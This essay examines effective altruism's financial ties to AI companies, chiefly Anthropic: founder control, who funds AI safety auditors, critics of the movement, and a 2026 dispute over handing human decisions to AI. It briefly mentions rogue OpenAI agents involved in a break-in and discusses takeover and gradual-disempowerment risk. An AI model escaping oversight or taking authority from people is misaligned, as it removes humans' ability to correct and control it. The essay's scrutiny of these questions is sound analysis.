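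The founders can give away their wealth without giving up control. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the seven founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, points out that a founder can give away 98% of his or her stake and still help decide how to cast those votes. The main check on the founders is a trust that elects most of the board and whose members have no financial interest in the company, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Amodei wrote in January that the thing to worry about was "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The pledges could reduce the founders' share of that wealth, but they don't change who directs a company that might have the most capable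 AI in the world.

### Critics who think the movement is too close to the companies

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, argued in Wired in 2022 that effective altruism's kind of AI safety work contributes to the race to build advanced AI. History partly supports her, since people who feared AI helped fund OpenAI, and some of its researchers then left to start a competitor, Anthropic. It is harder to know how much slower the race would have been without them, because Google and Microsoft had plenty of money and their own reasons to compete.

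The philosopher Alice Crary (2024), in *Open to Debate*, objects that effective altruism seldom recommends social change and so reinforces the status quo. She thinks this partly explains why it attracts so much money. She says the funders of longtermism are rushing to build AGI while they pay for safety programmes to protect everyone from their own systems.

Crary's first claim is too broad. Olvera points out that the movement was the first big funder of the American campaign to allow more housing, and that it helped ban the pesticides most often used in suicides in poor farming countries. Both campaigns changed laws, but neither threatened the technology companies whose founders and staff supply much of the movement's money, so Crary's criticism holds up better on AI.

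The neglectedness test also steers funders away from political institutions. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that it doesn't invest more in American democracy partly because the problem is "not as neglected" as others. This follows from the framework, but a field can still be losing even when it has a lot of people and money.

Émile Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and warns that its listing will bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the same circles, mainly cites how effective altruists behaved the last time they were rich. MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried to make money to give away and, according to Torres, helped spread the false impression that Bankman-Fried lived modestly. The organisation behind the Centre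 for Effective Altruism bought an $18.5 million mansion in Oxfordshire for events.

This is a fair reason to ask who will oversee the new money, but it has little bearing on whether AI might take over. The comparison with FTX is also imperfect. Courts could reclaim grants funded by fraud, but Anthropic's employees earned their shares at a company with real customers, so charities should be able to keep what they receive. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes the related complaint that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.

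Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are now too entangled with AI companies and too willing to give AI charge of the future. Williams wants humanists to lead instead.

### Who pays the auditors

Williams could be right without anyone taking a bribe. A charity that expects most of its income from Anthropic's shareholders has a reason to avoid concluding that governments should stop Anthropic, even if nobody mentions it. Its staff may also already agree with Anthropic, because they come from the same social circles.

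Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI (which Yudkowsky founded) have published no rules on donations from these companies' employees.

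TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises the separate problem that if donations from AI shareholders pay for independent scrutiny, a fall in share prices would cut its budget. That could happen just when companies under financial pressure were most tempted to take risks. For now, Coefficient Giving pays for much of this work, including Redwood Research's, and most of its money still comes from Facebook shares.

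Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. She has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her because it serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal proves little, since a funder might honestly think her campaign ineffective. It would be stronger evidence if donors with AI shares went on to fund dozens of groups that study alignment and none that want to stop the companies.

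In 2017, Open Philanthropy wrote that it hesitated to provide too much of any organisation's budget, partly because the organisation might become accountable mainly to its funder. Having more donors would reduce this risk, but only if they don't all own shares in the same company.

### Critics who think it wants to restrict AI

In 2026 the movement also came under attack from people who want fewer limits on AI. In September the US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to strong-arm the military, and that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the ideology "dangerous". According to Forlini, the administration fears that regulation would help China and that slower AI development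 could hurt the stock market, and attacks on effective altruism are a way to discredit wider worries about AI before they lead to laws.

Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence software company Palantir, says in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026) that effective altruists are trying to "restrict your access to the most important technology of the 21st century". He compares them to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claimed special insight into the future and a right to make everyone else comply.

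The comparison is weaker because much of the public shares effective altruists' concern. In a Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Many effective altruists are also less alarmed than Sankar suggests. Olvera says that most people she knows in AI safety work on concrete problems such as cybersecurity and export controls, and that many of them joined because of AI, not effective altruism. She adds that MacAskill was disappointed by the arguments of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the best-known book by the movement's pessimists.

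Sankar and Williams seem to contradict each other, since one thinks effective altruists want to hold AI back and the other thinks they can't, but both could be partly right. A law requiring expensive tests before release might prevent a disaster and also protect the few companies that can afford them. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The donation could be a sincere effort to limit its own industry, a way to burden smaller rivals, or both. The best answer to Sankar is to judge each rule by whom it restricts, and to worry when it leaves powerful AI under the control of a few.

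### Whether insiders change the companies

People who take jobs at AI companies usually reply that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, and that it is better if the builders are worried. Some evidence suggests that they make a difference. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at OpenAI and Anthropic and reshaping both companies. OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face break-in, though it could have refused.

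Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's own filing as saying that the company will accept evaluators who work inside it but won't slow the development of advanced AI unless the whole industry does. Its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic's leaders have worried about dangerous AI for at least a decade, so they should be the people most able to make an AI company put safety before speed. Yet competition seems to let them add precautions without giving them much room to slow down.

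Amodei has said that AI may need limits on how far it can improve itself without human supervision. In the same period, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90% of its codebase in September and was speeding up work on the next model. These statements are consistent as long as people actually supervise the work, but a company that needs to keep up with its rivals isn't the best judge of how much supervision is enough.

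### A motive is not a refutation

None of these ties shows that the argument for putting takeover first is wrong. Carlsmith was working for Open Philanthropy when he wrote his report, but anyone can check whether his conclusion follows from his six premises. Sankar's employer sells AI software to the military, and that doesn't refute him either.

Ties to AI companies matter more when nobody can check an estimate. Carlsmith's 40% probability for his premise about alignment is a personal judgement, and so is any figure for how much risk a billion dollars removes. A reader who gives such a number weight is trusting the person who supplied it, and has to ask whether that person would have given the same number if it were wrong.

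An invented example shows how much to discount praise from an expert with a financial stake. Suppose half of all alignment programmes work. An independent expert approves 80% of the ones that work and 20% of the ones that don't, so a programme with that expert's approval has an 80% chance of working. An expert who owns shares in the company approves 90% of the ones that work and 60% of the ones that don't. The shareholder's approval raises the chance only from 50% to 60%, so it deserves much less weight than the independent expert's. Rejection by either expert lowers the chance to 20%, so the shareholder's criticism deserves as much weight as the independent expert's.

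It is less clear which estimates to discount, because an AI company gains if people believe that AI can be managed with care, while a safety charity gains if the danger looks large. Some people may exaggerate without any financial motive. Olvera suspects that more of the movement's pessimists convey a higher chance of catastrophe than they privately believe, because they want to spur others to act.

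Companies and charities do share an interest in the belief that alignment research works, because it justifies the charities' grants and lets the companies keep building. Readers should therefore discount steps 4 and 7 of the argument most heavily, which claim that work can lower the risk and that alignment deserves the money ahead of AI's other problems. They can do this and still take the danger very seriously.

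### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 a public argument broke out over whether people should ever deliberately give up decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. Supporters of the idea compare it to self-driving cars. They think it makes sense for people to drive far less once the cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers.

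Mills also collected Amodei's past remarks. In February, Amodei said that people would want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps drawing on human values. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

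Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose companies compete with Anthropic, both spoke in favor of human control. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", though he added that people don't always think a handover would be good.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task such as designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports his complaint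 that they repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Axios stood by its original report. The Straits Times noted that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks.

His distinction is sensible, and a self-driving car doesn't threaten democracy. But deciding who receives what in an economy is much closer to governing than to driving, so the 2024 essay is hard to reconcile with his reply. People could also lose control by handing over one task after another, each for a good reason, as writers on gradual disempowerment fear.

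This dispute gives some support to Williams's claim about openness to a handover, although anonymous reports about one company can't show what effective altruists in general believe. It also matters to the argument because someone who thinks a well-aligned AI should eventually run important parts of society has an extra reason to put alignment first, and less reason to mind people losing power. Readers who disagree have less reason to accept the ranking, even if they agree about the danger of takeover.

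### What would show whether the ties slowed the race

In 2017, Open Philanthropy rightly planned to review whether its partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Outsiders can rarely tell, because a director's influence shows mostly in what a company decides not to do. Board minutes and internal messages would help if they showed that a safety-minded director or researcher had delayed a release that lawyers or engineers wouldn't have delayed anyway.

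Researchers could also check whether companies with more effective altruists wait longer between training a model and releasing it, or give outside evaluators more access. That would be some evidence that the ties encourage restraint, though it wouldn't be conclusive, since cautious people may choose companies that are already cautious. Evidence that the ties hastened the race would include rivals releasing models earlier in response to Anthropic's releases, or records showing that no other investor would have funded Anthropic in its first two years.

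From 2027 it should also be possible to test whether groups that receive donations from Anthropic's employees criticise Anthropic as readily as they criticise OpenAI, and whether the company supports laws that would cost it more than they cost its competitors.

Even with good evidence of both effects, it would still be necessary to weigh them against each other. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk of takeover is 10% and that every extra year of preparation cuts it by a tenth. If the movement's money and people brought advanced AI forward by two years, they raised the risk to about 12.3%, and their safety work would have to cut that risk by 19% to bring it back to 10%. If they brought it forward by only six months, a cut of about 5% would be enough.
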